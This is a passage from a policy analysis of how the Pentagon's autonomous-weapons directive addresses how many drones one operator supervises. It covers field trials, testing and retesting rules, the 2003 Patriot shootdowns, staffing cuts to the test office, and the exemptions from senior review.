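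The model fits semi-autonomous drones better than supervised autonomous ones, because it counts only requests for help. A drone that has mistaken a bus for a missile launcher won't send a request, so the operator has to find the error by looking. If he checks each drone in turn for five seconds, he gets back to each one every 20 seconds with four drones, but only every 100 seconds with twenty. With twenty, he will often be too late to stop a drone that strikes within a minute of its mistake, even though he may have had no requests all day.

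### Trials with many vehicles

The largest published test of one person in charge of many real vehicles comes from OFFSET, a program of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that developed swarms for urban operations. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) studies the program's final field exercise, held at Fort Campbell in November 2021, and answers its title question "Yes!" Two "swarm commanders" took turns directing small drones and ground robots through a virtual-reality headset. On the main days the team had 81 to 93 real vehicles, plus at least 30 simulated ones.

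The researchers estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise, and collected 12,181 usable estimates over twelve shifts. They classed 3.2% as overload. The share was much higher when the commander had to hurry. It was 16% during a 35-minute demonstration for visitors, when the team wanted as many vehicles in the air as possible, and fell to 5% after most of the visitors had left.

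The two commanders were not typical operators, because they had helped develop the system, had been on the project since 2017 and used the interface for several hours a week. The ratio of commanders to vehicles also leaves out most of the crew, who watched for safety hazards in the field, changed batteries, ran the communications equipment and revived drones counted as disabled in the exercise.

The targets were also easy to identify. Printed codes stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives, and the vehicles looked up each code, so no commander had to decide whether a blurred figure was carrying a rifle or a shovel. The trial is therefore good evidence that one person can send a hundred vehicles around a town, but weak evidence about judgment over the use of force. The workload figures are also less reliable than their number suggests. The headset had no eye tracker, so the researchers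 took visual workload from a model of a different task. Several sensors failed, and because of rain, four of the twelve shifts took place in a hotel conference room with only simulated vehicles.

The most useful evidence on intervention comes from the 17 November shift, when the wireless network kept failing. The longest continuous overload of the exercise, four minutes and 15 seconds, occurred while the commander was struggling to send orders to only 30 simulated vehicles through the faulty system. About 45 minutes later the commander launched real vehicles in strong wind, and drones of one model began to fall out of the sky almost at once. But the display was not receiving data from the vehicles. The commander began trying to recall the drones six minutes after executing the mission plan, when the data had returned and teammates had been pressing for a recall.

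This unplanned test of the power to step in shows how the parts of an intervention depend on one another. The system had a recall command and a trained person ready to use it, but a fault in the data link delayed the order by minutes. More operators would not have fixed the link. The episode also shows that workload depends heavily on what is going wrong, so a fixed ratio is a crude way to control it.

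Selecting vehicles manually also added to the workload. One commander reported feeling "red lined" when he or she could not trust the software to assign vehicles and had to pick them individually, knowing that a mistake might endanger the safety crew. On the last shift, both commanders worked at once and split the area between them. The researchers recorded data for only one of them. That commander's workload stayed in the normal range throughout, even though the team had put 140 real vehicles in the launch area, its highest number. A single shift is weak evidence, but it is the only direct evidence from the exercise about adding a second person.

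Workload is an indirect measure of awareness, since a calm operator may have stopped following the drones. *FleetScape* (Xu, Garcia and colleagues, 2026) measured awareness directly. Six experienced drone pilots used a mixed-reality display to supervise simulated drones that inspected buildings. Each pilot supervised 5, 10 and 15 drones in separate seven-minute sessions. Three times per session, the researchers froze the simulation, hid the display and asked questions, such as how many drones had stopped and why. They scored the answers from 0 to 1 against the simulator's records.

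| Measure | 5 drones | 10 drones | 15 drones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Awareness of drones and safety (0 to 1) | 0.86 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.17 | 5.83 | 6.33 |
| Inspection points covered per drone | 39.6 | 38.2 | 32.1 |

The pilots' awareness of the state of their drones had already dropped sharply at ten drones, though output per drone had barely changed. Total output kept rising, from about 198 points with five drones to 382 with ten and 482 with fifteen, so a commander who judged the crew by results would conclude that fifteen was best, even though the pilots knew much less about their drones. One pilot called five comfortable and ten a stretch, and said of the largest fleet, "15 I only do in a simulator".

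Before the main sessions, Xu and colleagues calculated their system's fan-out, the number of drones one pilot can handle. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds, for an average of 24.81 seconds, which gives a fan-out of 10.6. They call this an upper bound that assumes reliable autonomy, and treat five to ten drones as the practical range. The study had only six pilots, so the exact scores are uncertain, and the researchers exclude military operations from their conclusions. Still, pilots lost track of individual drones at a number just below the upper bound, which is consistent with the queue model.

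The number of drones can also change during a mission, for instance when an operator takes over a colleague's. Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested such changes on 34 people recruited online. The participants watched seven-second clips of 4 to 24 simulated drones in four colors. One drone vanished partway through each clip, and participants named its color and rated their workload. Changes of two or four drones made no clear difference to accuracy, but people did worse when the number jumped by eight or more than when it stayed the same. Their reported workload remained elevated after small decreases in the number of drones.

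Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that the task was artificial, because software could report a missing drone. But the study suggests that an average ratio can miss the riskiest moments, since a unit might average 1:8 over a day and still overload an operator who suddenly receives eight more drones. Hunt and colleagues also note that a universal figure is impractical because the manageable number varies so much with the task, the controls and the behavior of the swarm. This supports the American government's case against a single number in the directive, but not against a separate number for each weapon.

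### Whether better autonomy makes high ratios safe

Supporters of large swarms reply that the calculation depends on how often a drone needs help, and that engineers can change this. If better software reduced each drone's requests from one every 10 minutes to one every 50, 20 drones would take up no more of the operator's time than four did before, and the queue would be no longer.

*GURU* (2026), a paper on automating complex engineering and operations, argues that controlling vehicles individually does not scale to large teams, but supervising a mission can. It cites DARPA's CODE program, in which one mission commander supervised several cooperating aircraft, including in trials without communications or GPS. The other team in the OFFSET exercise, whose work is described in *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), set out to test whether one operator could command more than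 150 vehicles. In a statement from Oregon State University, Adams compared the swarm commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes small adjustments to it. On this view, the commander directs a handful of groups, so the number of vehicles is the wrong measure of workload.

The argument is convincing for flying, navigating and dividing tasks, but weaker for selecting targets. However well a semi-autonomous drone flies, an operator must choose each target or specific group of targets. A play can assign thirty drones to search a district, but the operator still has to judge what they find, and better software may increase this work by finding more targets per hour.

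With supervised autonomous drones, the software chooses the targets, which can remove most requests to the operator. The operator then mainly watches for rare errors, which people do badly. Someone with little to do becomes less engaged and slower to intervene, which researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. When the automation fails, the work may return all at once, as it did for the OFFSET commander who had to pick vehicles by hand. A ratio of drones to operators that suits a normal day can be far too high for the few minutes when the operator has to step in.

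Good autonomy might still make the weapon safer overall. If the software makes one wrong attack in a million, and a tired operator would have prevented few of those, another operator adds little safety. But a developer who argues this is relying on the software instead of human supervision. The argument supports approving the drones as autonomous weapons without supervision, but it doesn't show that one person can stop twenty of them in time.

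Adams's claim is more modest than some of the publicity. Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* answers its own question with "Absolutely". According to The Corvallis Advocate's *OSU Research*, Adams told reporters that the work was a first step toward more data, not a final solution that showed everything was fine.

### A limit on the design

Developers could write a ratio of one operator to 20 drones into the employment concept. If the drones are semi-autonomous, the developers can still let requests wait or group the targets, and the termination clause also lets them cancel requests that get no answer. These options are cheaper than adding staff, so the clauses encourage developers to design systems that need few operators. The directive limits the ratio only if the design depends on quick answers, because the operator could not then make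 the "informed and appropriate decisions" that the interface is meant to support.

Supervised autonomous drones are harder to reconcile with 1:20, because a late answer means damage and the developers have to show that the operator can intervene before the damage becomes unacceptable. If a mistaken attack takes 30 seconds and the operator needs 100 seconds to look at every drone, the design fails unless something directs him to the right one. The developers could add alarms, slow the attack or make the drones stop automatically in doubtful cases. If these failed, they would have to assign fewer drones to each operator or stop describing the drones as operator-supervised. The definition therefore implies a maximum number of drones per operator for any design, but the developers can stop using the label instead of adding people.

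If the developers planned for one operator per four drones and the unit later moves to one per twenty, these clauses add almost nothing. The interface is as clear as before, the stop button still works, and every drone still ends an engagement that it cannot complete as intended. Only the time each drone must wait for the operator has changed. Whether the operator can still stop the right drone in time would have to be tested with twenty drones, because it can't be inferred from a trial with four.

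## Testing and training: whether trials would expose an overloaded operator

Section 3 of the directive requires extensive testing but never mentions operators. A realistic trial with one operator and twenty drones would probably show whether he can keep up, but Section 3 does not require such a trial, so any duty to test the crew has to come from elsewhere.

### What the tests have to show

In developmental testing, engineers check a weapon while still building it. In operational testing, military units use it under conditions close to combat. The Department of Defense also requires verification, which checks whether the weapon meets its specification, and validation, which checks whether it suits its intended use. These requirements apply however the department buys the weapon, and whether or not the Pentagon's central test office oversees the program.

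Testing, training and doctrine must also provide "sufficient confidence" that a weapon will work as anticipated against enemies who adapt and is robust enough to minimize failures. The details in Section 3 all concern the machine, including repeated cyber testing and analysis of unanticipated behavior. For weapons that use AI, testers must also check that the AI is robust and that engineers can quickly reprogram it with new data. Nobody has to record how many weapons each operator supervised or how busy he was.

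The requirement for realism also applies to the crew. Federal law defines operational testing as a field test, under realistic combat conditions, of whether a weapon is effective and suitable for "typical military users". The two swarm commanders at Fort Campbell, who had helped to develop the system, would hardly count as typical. If a weapon's developers plan for one operator per twenty drones, a trial with five operators for the same twenty drones isn't realistic either. The Pentagon's usual definition of suitability also covers human factors, training and whether the services can supply the people a weapon needs.

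The directive also defines "failure" to include human error, so a test team that counted only software faults would ignore part of the definition. The director of operational test and evaluation, who heads the central test office, must evaluate whether tests of the weapons that office oversees give enough confidence that developers have minimized failures.

A weapon designed for 1:20 should therefore be tested at 1:20. But the testers still decide how hard the trial is. Almost any operator would pass if two targets appeared per hour and fail if thirty appeared at once. The directive sets no rate of targets, length of shift or passing score for the operator.

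### From a trial with four drones to use with twenty

Suppose testers run an eight-hour trial with four drones at the pace assumed in the queue model. The operator receives about 192 requests, of which about seven wait more than 30 seconds. With twenty drones, the model predicts about 390 such waits out of 960 requests, whereas scaling up the trial result in proportion to the number of drones would give only 35. The four-drone trial gives testers little warning of this increase, because its operator is busy 13% of the time and rarely has two drones waiting.

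A trial of operator-supervised autonomous drones may also fail to expose an overloaded operator because the operator's main job is to catch rare mistakes. If the software picks a wrong target once in 1,000 engagements, a trial of 300 engagements has a 74% chance of containing no such mistake, in which case even an operator who paid no attention would go unnoticed. Even with no wrong attacks in 300 engagements, testers could be 95% confident only that the true rate of wrong attacks was below about 1%.

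Testers can get around this by planting mistakes, for example by making a simulated drone select a bus. If they plant 60 and the operator stops every one in time, they can be 95% confident that he would miss fewer than 5% of such mistakes under those conditions. They would need to space the mistakes widely, because an operator who expects a mistake every few minutes watches more closely than one who sees a mistake once a month. They would also need to repeat the exercise at each ratio of drones to operators the unit might use. This takes many hours of trials, so a hurried program could easily cut it.

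Paragraph 2.5.a gives the test director a way to require planted mistakes, though the directive itself doesn't require them. The director oversees the development of standards for realistic operational testing, including what data testers collect. A standard requiring testers to record the ratio and the planted mistakes the operator missed would not need an amendment to the directive.

### Retesting after the ratio changes

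In the test case, the drones have already passed their trials when the unit moves from 1:4 to 1:20. Section 3 has two provisions for later changes. After the first operational tests, any further "changes to the system" must undergo appropriate testing to ensure they have not degraded critical safety features. The service that owns the weapon must also monitor for changes to "the system design or operational environment" that require more testing. The unit has changed neither the drones nor the place where they fly, so on an ordinary reading neither provision applies.

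A more literal reading supports the opposite conclusion. The directive takes its definition of "weapon system" from the department's dictionary of military terms, which has long included personnel along with the weapon and its equipment. Under that definition, a unit that replaces five operators with one has changed the system. If the operator's power to stop an attack is a critical safety feature, the unit has probably degraded that feature too.

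This is the best textual argument for a retest, though the surrounding provisions weaken it. They deal with software, "operating states" and transitions between them, which suggests that the drafters had engineering changes in mind. The monitoring provision also refers to the system's design, a narrower term than the system itself. The test director has some power to settle the matter, because under Section 3 this later testing takes place "as directed by" that office. The director could therefore choose whether to order a new trial when the crew ratio changes. For weapons that need senior review, a separate clause also requires monitoring of changes in "use", which covers a higher ratio much more easily.

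### Thresholds for software and training for people

Under paragraph 2.3.b, the under secretary for research and engineering must oversee research priorities that include "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for the performance of autonomy". The paragraph gives no figures, and because the thresholds are only a research priority, a weapon could reach the field before anyone had set one. Still, the department accepts that software should have to meet a minimum, while the directive calls for no minimum for the people who supervise it.

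A simple threshold could require operators to answer 95% of requests within 30 seconds and stop 95% of planted mistakes while each handles as many drones as the unit plans to assign. The first condition alone would impose the queue model's limit of five drones per operator.

One reason to treat software and people differently is that test results from one copy of a program apply to every copy, whereas operators differ from one another and have bad days. But armies already set minimum scores for people, such as the marksmanship tests that soldiers must pass. Testers can also measure how a group of typical operators performs at a given ratio without predicting how each one will do.

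The directive comes closer to setting a minimum of staff or attention through the department's AI ethics principles. It requires the under secretary for research and engineering and the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer to jointly write "concrete, testable requirements" for putting the principles into practice. Since the first principle calls for appropriate levels of judgment and care, these officials must find a way to test for judgment, at least in weapons that use AI. Testing at the planned ratio of weapons to operators would be a natural choice, but the directive lets the officials decide what to require.

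The directive makes the under secretary for personnel and readiness responsible only for training policy, for individuals and for whole units and staffs, and not for crew limits. A unit could train as a group at a ratio of 1:20 under such a policy without the directive requiring anyone in the personnel office to ask whether that ratio is sensible.

The services must certify that operators have been trained in the weapon's capabilities, doctrine and tactics so that they can exercise appropriate judgment. The certification covers the training, so an operator who trained with four drones still counts as trained when he receives twenty. If the service rewrites its tactics for the higher ratio, operators need training in the new tactics, which at least gives instructors a chance to object. The services must also review training periodically to ensure that operators and commanders understand the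 limits of a weapon's autonomy under realistic conditions, but the directive doesn't say how often.

Training can justify giving one person more drones to handle if operators learn to make careful decisions in less time. But a service could also train operators to approve strikes faster without thinking any better, and a training certificate would not show which of the two they had learned.

### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

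Trained crews can fail to supervise a weapon, as happened with the US Army's Patriot air-defense system. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft during the invasion of Iraq, more than nine years before the first version of the directive. The shootdowns therefore can't show whether the directive works, but they are an example of what its training clauses would need to prevent.

On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait classified a returning British Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and shot it down, killing both airmen. According to the British board of inquiry, the crew had about a minute to decide. They were fully trained, but their training had focused on recognizing generic threats rather than false alarms. They also lacked a full picture of the airspace because their battery's communications equipment was still in transit. The Tornado's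 system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, after the system mistook his F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Scharre recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit had brought its launchers to readiness as a precaution. The system was in an automatic mode, so it fired without an order.

In January 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported that Patriot had done well against Iraqi missiles but criticized the equipment used to identify friendly aircraft and the poor sharing of information between air-defense units. It found that Patriot's largely automatic operation and the Army's training of operators to trust the software suited a heavy missile attack better than the war the crews actually fought. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past some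 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances to misidentify an aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to happen eventually. The task force recommended more operator involvement and control, along with changes to software, displays and training.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, studied the shootdowns for the Army. He concluded that the Army had automated Patriot's controls without thinking enough about the crew's remaining job, and had drilled crews in routines instead of teaching them to supervise an automatic system. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), written for CNAS, he argued that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in effect a fully automatic one. He also reported that operational tests had revealed the misclassification problem years before it killed anyone, but that neither the software upgrades nor the training had dealt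 with it adequately.

The Army later improved the software that classifies aircraft and missiles, gave battalion command posts satellite radios to reach higher headquarters, and added advanced training for some Patriot specialists. Hawley thought the Army made more progress on technology than on training, partly because it kept moving experienced people to other posts.

A limit on the number of weapons per operator would probably not have saved either aircraft. Each Patriot crew ran a single battery, and its main problems were too little time to decide, poor information and too much trust in the software. More people with the same training might have trusted it just as much. The directive improves on the Army's practice in 2003 by requiring operators to understand the limits of a weapon's autonomy. That knowledge helps only if operators have time to use it, and an operator with twenty drones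 has less time to question what each one is doing.

### Who does the checking

On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the central test office to be reduced to 30 civilian posts and 15 assigned military personnel, and its contractor staff support to end within a week. He wrote in the order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential work in the office, and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

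Counts of the earlier staff differ. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 82 civilians and 12 military personnel. A letter from members of the congressional armed services committees, published by Senator Warren's office (2026), gives 126 authorized civilian posts. The most detailed breakdown is in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

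| Authorized civilian posts | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Front office and unassigned | 17 | 8 | 8 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

By January 2026 the office had regained about a quarter of the lost posts. The air and land teams, which probably handle most armed drones, remained furthest below their old size. The office also cut the programs it oversees from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025, partly for reasons other than staffing. Even so, the remaining staff told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They warned that weapons might reach troops with undocumented shortfalls. An operator who cannot keep up is a shortfall that is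 easy to miss, because the drones themselves may work perfectly.

The cuts matter most for weapons on the "middle tier of acquisition", a fast track for building prototypes and fielding new equipment. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 such efforts, according to GAO findings in the letter published by Senator Warren's office. Section 3 applies to any autonomous weapon among the other 95 or so, but the test director's duty to evaluate the results covers only weapons under the office's oversight. A service that wants one of the other weapons does its own testing, without that independent check. Test office staff told GAO they were concerned that services could use the fast track to avoid some operational tests.

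The department gave GAO only technical comments on the report. By June 2026, the test office was studying its own workforce and workload in response to questions from Congress. The defense act for fiscal year 2026 requires the secretary to request enough money for the office to do its job, and the lawmakers' letter argued that the department was not meeting this requirement. An earlier GAO report, from December 2025, recommended that test policies require continuing input from the people who will use a weapon, who might notice an impossible workload before anyone measured it. The department fully agreed with seven of the report's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to the letter, it had acted on none of the 13 by August 2026.

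By 31 July 2026 the department had also removed the test office's unclassified annual reports from its website, which makes it harder for the public to find out whether testers used the crew that a unit would have in combat. *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (Terrill, 2026) reported that the Pentagon defended the cuts to the office as a way to save money.

The department also has few people who might turn "appropriate levels of judgment and care" into a test. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, examines the office of the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, whose Responsible AI Division had the task of building trust in AI through assessment, testing and monitoring. The division had filled three of its ten authorized posts by February 2026, and GAO found that the department was "unlikely to fill vacant positions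 or increase staffing", according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

*Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's responsible-AI plan remained incomplete in April 2026. The working council on responsible AI did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials told GAO that the division had not organized meetings because of other work, including guidance on generative AI.

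GAO recommended that the department address the division's staffing needs and define the council's responsibilities and meeting schedule. The department agreed with both recommendations but had carried out neither by 22 October, and it did not answer NPR's question about when it would. In January, Hegseth had argued that the risks of moving too slowly on military AI outweighed "the impacts of imperfect alignment" and called the department's long staffing and committee cycles unacceptable.

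GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment. The ten projects included surveillance and planning tools as well as weapons, so the answers don't show how many armed systems go unmonitored. But if a unit goes from one operator for every four drones to one for every twenty after the drones have passed their trials, monitoring is the main way the testers could find out.

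## The senior review, its exemptions and its waiver

Three senior officials must approve some autonomous weapons before the department develops them, and again before units receive them. Any one of the three can block a weapon, so a service that plans for one operator per twenty drones may have to defend that plan to all three. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons and many defensive ones from this review, and the deputy secretary can waive it for other weapons in an emergency.

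### Two stages of approval

The military services, U.S. Special Operations Command and the defense agencies send requests for review of their own weapons to the Emerging Capabilities Policy Office, which works for the under secretary for policy. The first review comes before formal development. For a major program, that is before Milestone B, the decision to start engineering the weapon for production. For a smaller program, it is before the phase that follows the preliminary design review. The second review comes before fielding, which means making the weapon available for operational use.

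The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff decide at both stages. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them at the first, and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment at the second. The 2012 version assigned both decisions to the under secretary for policy, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, whose office the department later split in two.

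Experiments do not need senior approval. Horowitz told reporters in 2023 that the policy did not cover the science and technology phase, which Breaking Defense described as laboratory work, early prototypes and field experiments. A service could therefore spend years testing one operator with 20 drones before any senior review. Such trials are the best way to learn whether an operator can cope, but they can also settle the crew size before the first review.

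The Department of Defense calls for both reviews when it develops a weapon and then fields it. A drone that the department buys ready-made therefore seems to need only the second review, which has a different checklist.

| Subject | Before formal development | Before fielding |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design makes appropriate levels possible in the planned use | Demonstrations have shown that the weapon, tactics and training make them possible |
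| Attacks | Each stays within the intended time and area, or the weapon stops or gets more input | No separate check |
| Risks to non-targets | The design and concept of employment account for them | No separate check |
| Failures | The design minimizes them | Safeguards are in place, with monitoring for later changes |
| Testing | Plans exist | Tests covered realistic conditions and showed that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
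| Operators | No separate check | They have adequate training and tactics, and an interface they can understand |
| AI | Plans exist for following the ethical principles | Deployment and use will follow the principles |
| Law | A preliminary legal review is complete | A full legal review is complete |

### Where crew numbers could enter

In 2012, the first checklist required reviewers to check only whether the design could allow appropriate judgment. The 2023 version requires them to check whether it can do so "in the envisioned planning and employment processes for the weapon". They can hardly judge that without knowing how many drones each operator will supervise. For example, a service might submit an autonomous drone with controls like those of a semi-autonomous weapon. If the operator received requests at the rate used in the queue model, reviewers could learn that two in five requests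 would wait more than half a minute when one operator supervised 20 drones. They could reject the design for that reason alone.

The check on the concept of employment is also new. The officials must verify that the weapon's design and concept together account for risks to people and objects that are not targets. If the developers count on an operator to notice that a drone has targeted a bus, that safeguard depends partly on how long he has to look at each drone. The number of drones per operator matters much less if they rely entirely on the software. As examples of what to examine, the directive lists the logic for selecting and engaging targets "and other relevant processes or measures", a phrase broad enough to include staffing.

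Neither addition appears in the second checklist, so a ready-made drone would probably not be subject to either. The fielding review does, however, require that someone has demonstrated that the weapon's interfaces, doctrine, tactics and training allow appropriate judgment. If the written tactics assign twenty drones to each operator, a demonstration with four per operator does not show that those tactics allow it. If the tactics leave the number to the unit, the officials might approve the weapon without learning what ratio the demonstration used. The directive does not list the documents a service must submit, so the reviewers or their staff would have to ask for a crew plan.

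Reviewers could also approve the drones on condition that no operator supervises more than four of them. That would limit the workload for a single weapon, which fits the American argument that the right level of judgment varies by weapon. The directive neither provides for such conditions nor forbids them. Its flow chart shows only two results: the program proceeds, or the department does not develop or field the weapon.

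### Who advises the reviewers

Three officials at this level will not usually calculate queue lengths themselves. The 2023 directive created the Autonomous Weapon Systems Working Group to support them, and ten offices send representatives:

- the under secretary for policy, who appoints the chair
- the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment
- the under secretary for research and engineering
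- the department's general counsel
- the chief digital and artificial intelligence officer
- the director of operational test and evaluation
- the Joint Staff directorates for strategy and plans (J5), for communications and cyber (J6), and for force structure, resources and assessment (J8)
- the legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs

The under secretary for personnel and readiness has no seat in the group, so nobody there has the job of speaking for the department's personnel policy, the obvious basis for questioning a crew plan. J8 comes closest because it handles force structure, meaning the number and kinds of units the military has, and its representative may well know whether a service has enough operators. But J8 also deals with resources, and could just as easily welcome a plan that needs one operator instead of five. The test director's representative is perhaps better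 placed to object, because that office can ask whether the trials used the planned ratio.

The services are not members either, but they may ask the group whether a weapon needs review and what problems the reviewers might raise. A service could use that advice to correct an unrealistic crew plan early. The group only advises. Its role under the directive is to help the officials consider "the full range of relevant DoD interests", but the directive doesn't name those interests.

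Zachary Kallenborn, then a policy fellow at George Mason University, told Breaking Defense that the group seemed useful but that much would depend on who sat on it and how the department used it. Scharre said that under the 2012 directive it had not been clear whom to talk to or how to start a review. Klare thought commanders and project managers would take the clearer steps as permission to proceed. When a weapon needs review, the new procedure makes it easier for a service to get approval and gives someone a regular occasion to ask about staffing.

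### Weapons that need no senior review

The Department of Defense exempts four kinds of weapon:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to act autonomously
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend platforms or installations with people in them against time-critical or saturation attacks, and that engage only materiel, meaning equipment and not people
- operator-supervised autonomous weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, also only against materiel
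- autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against materiel, for example some forms of electronic attack

The rest of the directive still applies to these weapons, including the requirement to allow appropriate human judgment. But they go through the ordinary acquisition process, and the three officials do not have to examine them.

#### One operator and a whole formation

If the drones in the test case are semi-autonomous, no senior official has to review the plan, whether the ratio is 1:4, 1:20 or anything else. The exemption applies even if the operator lacks time to select targets carefully, so the weapons that rely most on an operator's decisions can reach units without a senior check on the operator's workload.

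An operator may also select a specific target group instead of individual targets. If reconnaissance finds a formation of thirty tanks and each decision takes 40 seconds, deciding on them one by one takes twenty minutes. Approving the formation as a group takes a single 40-second decision. Group approval is reasonable in open desert, where one look may confirm that every vehicle is a tank, but much less so on a road that civilians also use.

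The glossary sets no maximum size for such a group, and Just Security points out that the department has not made clear how tightly bounded a group must be. A unit short of operators could therefore reduce their work by having them approve larger groups, and the weapons would still count as semi-autonomous as long as each group was discrete.

Procedures can also determine a weapon's category. A "fire and forget" missile counts as semi-autonomous even though it finds its target by itself, because tactics maximize the chance that its seeker will detect only the targets an operator selected. Someone has to follow those tactics, for example by checking what else is near the target before launch. If an operator skips the check because they are also managing nineteen other drones, the missile is still officially semi-autonomous, but the reason for classifying it that way is weaker.

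Some weapons can operate fully autonomously, but the military fields them as semi-autonomous "by doctrine and policy alone", according to Just Security. Their exemption from senior review depends on whether anyone intends to use the autonomous mode. When an operator cannot keep up with requests, the quickest way to catch up is to let the software select the targets, so overloading operators creates pressure to use a mode that the reviewers have not examined.

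#### Defense against a saturation attack

A saturation attack sends so many missiles or drones at once that they may overwhelm the defenses. If forty drones approach a base within two minutes and an operator needs 20 seconds to decide about each, the decisions take 800 seconds in all. Seven operators would have to work without a pause and divide the targets perfectly, so even a large crew could easily fail to keep up. In this situation, an overwhelmed operator lets Patriot or Aegis choose its own targets and fire, and the directive exempts supervised weapons used this way from the senior review.

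The case for the exemption is strong when the alternative is to let the attack through. The weapons may engage only materiel, the defense is local, and the operator does not have to judge every shot. He can watch the overall battle and stop the whole system with one command, however many targets there are. His workload then depends less on the number of attackers than on how hard it is to notice a mistake among them.

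Noticing a mistake can be very hard, as the Patriot crews found in 2003. The restriction to materiel would not have protected the pilots they killed, because an aircraft is materiel even with people inside. The 2012 directive instead barred these defenses from "selecting humans as targets", but that would not have protected the pilots either, because the software mistook their aircraft for missiles.

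The 2023 update also extended the exemption to networked defense, in which the weapon need not be at the installation or on the platform it protects. The exemption does not require a separate operator for each site, so a service could put one person in a distant control room in charge of the defenses of several bases. This would work well unless two bases came under attack at once. If each base has a serious alert 5% of the time and the alerts are independent, one operator with six bases would face at least two simultaneous alerts about 3% of the time, though an enemy could make the overlap certain by coordinating attacks.

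Breaking Defense argued that under the new rule a weapon may still fire if the network fails, the remote operator can't see what is happening and no supervisor is on site. This could save lives if an enemy jams the network before a missile attack, or kill people if the weapon fires in error. But the exemption covers only operator-supervised weapons, and a weapon designed to keep firing with nobody able to stop it would not count as one.

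#### Drones that defend other drones

The third exemption, added in 2023, covers the defense of uncrewed vehicles and vessels. It is broader than the older exemptions in one respect, because it does not require the defense to be local or the attack to be either time-critical or a saturation attack. This is odd, because losing an uncrewed vehicle does not usually kill anyone on the defending side, which makes haste harder to justify.

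Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that "the word 'defending' is doing a ton of work" in this exemption. He imagined a robot dog that carries supplies and has an autonomous cannon to protect itself. If it wandered near enemy tanks, it could fight them without senior approval of the cannon, as long as it did not target people. But Breaking Defense pointed out that enemy tanks usually have people in them, and Kallenborn saw "a lot of vagueness" in the rule.

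The same reasoning could apply to the test case. A service could describe twenty armed drones as escorts for surveillance drones over enemy territory and put one operator in charge of them all. The description would have to be accurate, since the exemption depends on how the department intends to use the weapon, and drones sent to hunt for vehicles are not escorts. Even true escorts would lose the exemption if the design and concept left one operator, supervising twenty drones, unable to stop a mistaken attack in time. An excessive ratio would then require the service to seek senior approval.

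The service first judges whether its own weapon is exempt. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment must ensure that acquisition rules require a written record of that judgment, which should be in place before formal development and again before fielding. The record must explain that the intended use falls within an exemption. It does not have to state the crew size, although a careful account of how operators will supervise the weapon would include it.

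Counter-drone officials are also under pressure to act quickly. In a memo dated 5 November 2026, Hegseth told them to record any delay or denial of a request to use counter-drone capabilities as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the counter-drone task force, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*. Under the memo, completed legal reviews still go to the general counsel's office. The memo concerns counter-drone approvals in general, and many of these weapons would be exempt from senior review anyway. But an official who delayed a weapon to ask for more operators would now have to record the delay, while approving it with too few would leave no comparable record.

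### Raising the ratio after approval

Suppose instead that the drones are operator-supervised, hunt enemy vehicles, and received senior approval with one operator for every four. The directive requires a new review of a modified weapon if any of these differ substantially from what the officials approved:

- the system's algorithms
- its intended missions
- its intended operational environments
- its intended targets
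- the countermeasures that developers expect an enemy to use

The difference must also be large enough to "fall outside the scope of what was previously approved". The list does not include the ratio of operators to weapons, and the test case holds all five listed items constant, so on a plain reading the move from 1:4 to 1:20 does not trigger a review. The 2012 directive had no such list.

The counter-argument is that the officials approved a design that allowed appropriate judgment under the planning and employment processes they reviewed. If those processes gave each operator four drones, nobody has verified that the design allows such judgment with twenty. Paragraph 4.1 exempts a weapon from review only if a previous approval covers it, and an approval based on four drones per operator arguably does not cover twenty.

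Two details of wording support this argument. The directive introduces its examples of weapons that need approval with the word "include", which suggests that the list is not complete. The flow chart's test is only whether the system is "not substantially different from what was previously approved", with no mention of algorithms, missions or any other item. A fivefold change in the number of drones per operator could easily count as a substantial difference.

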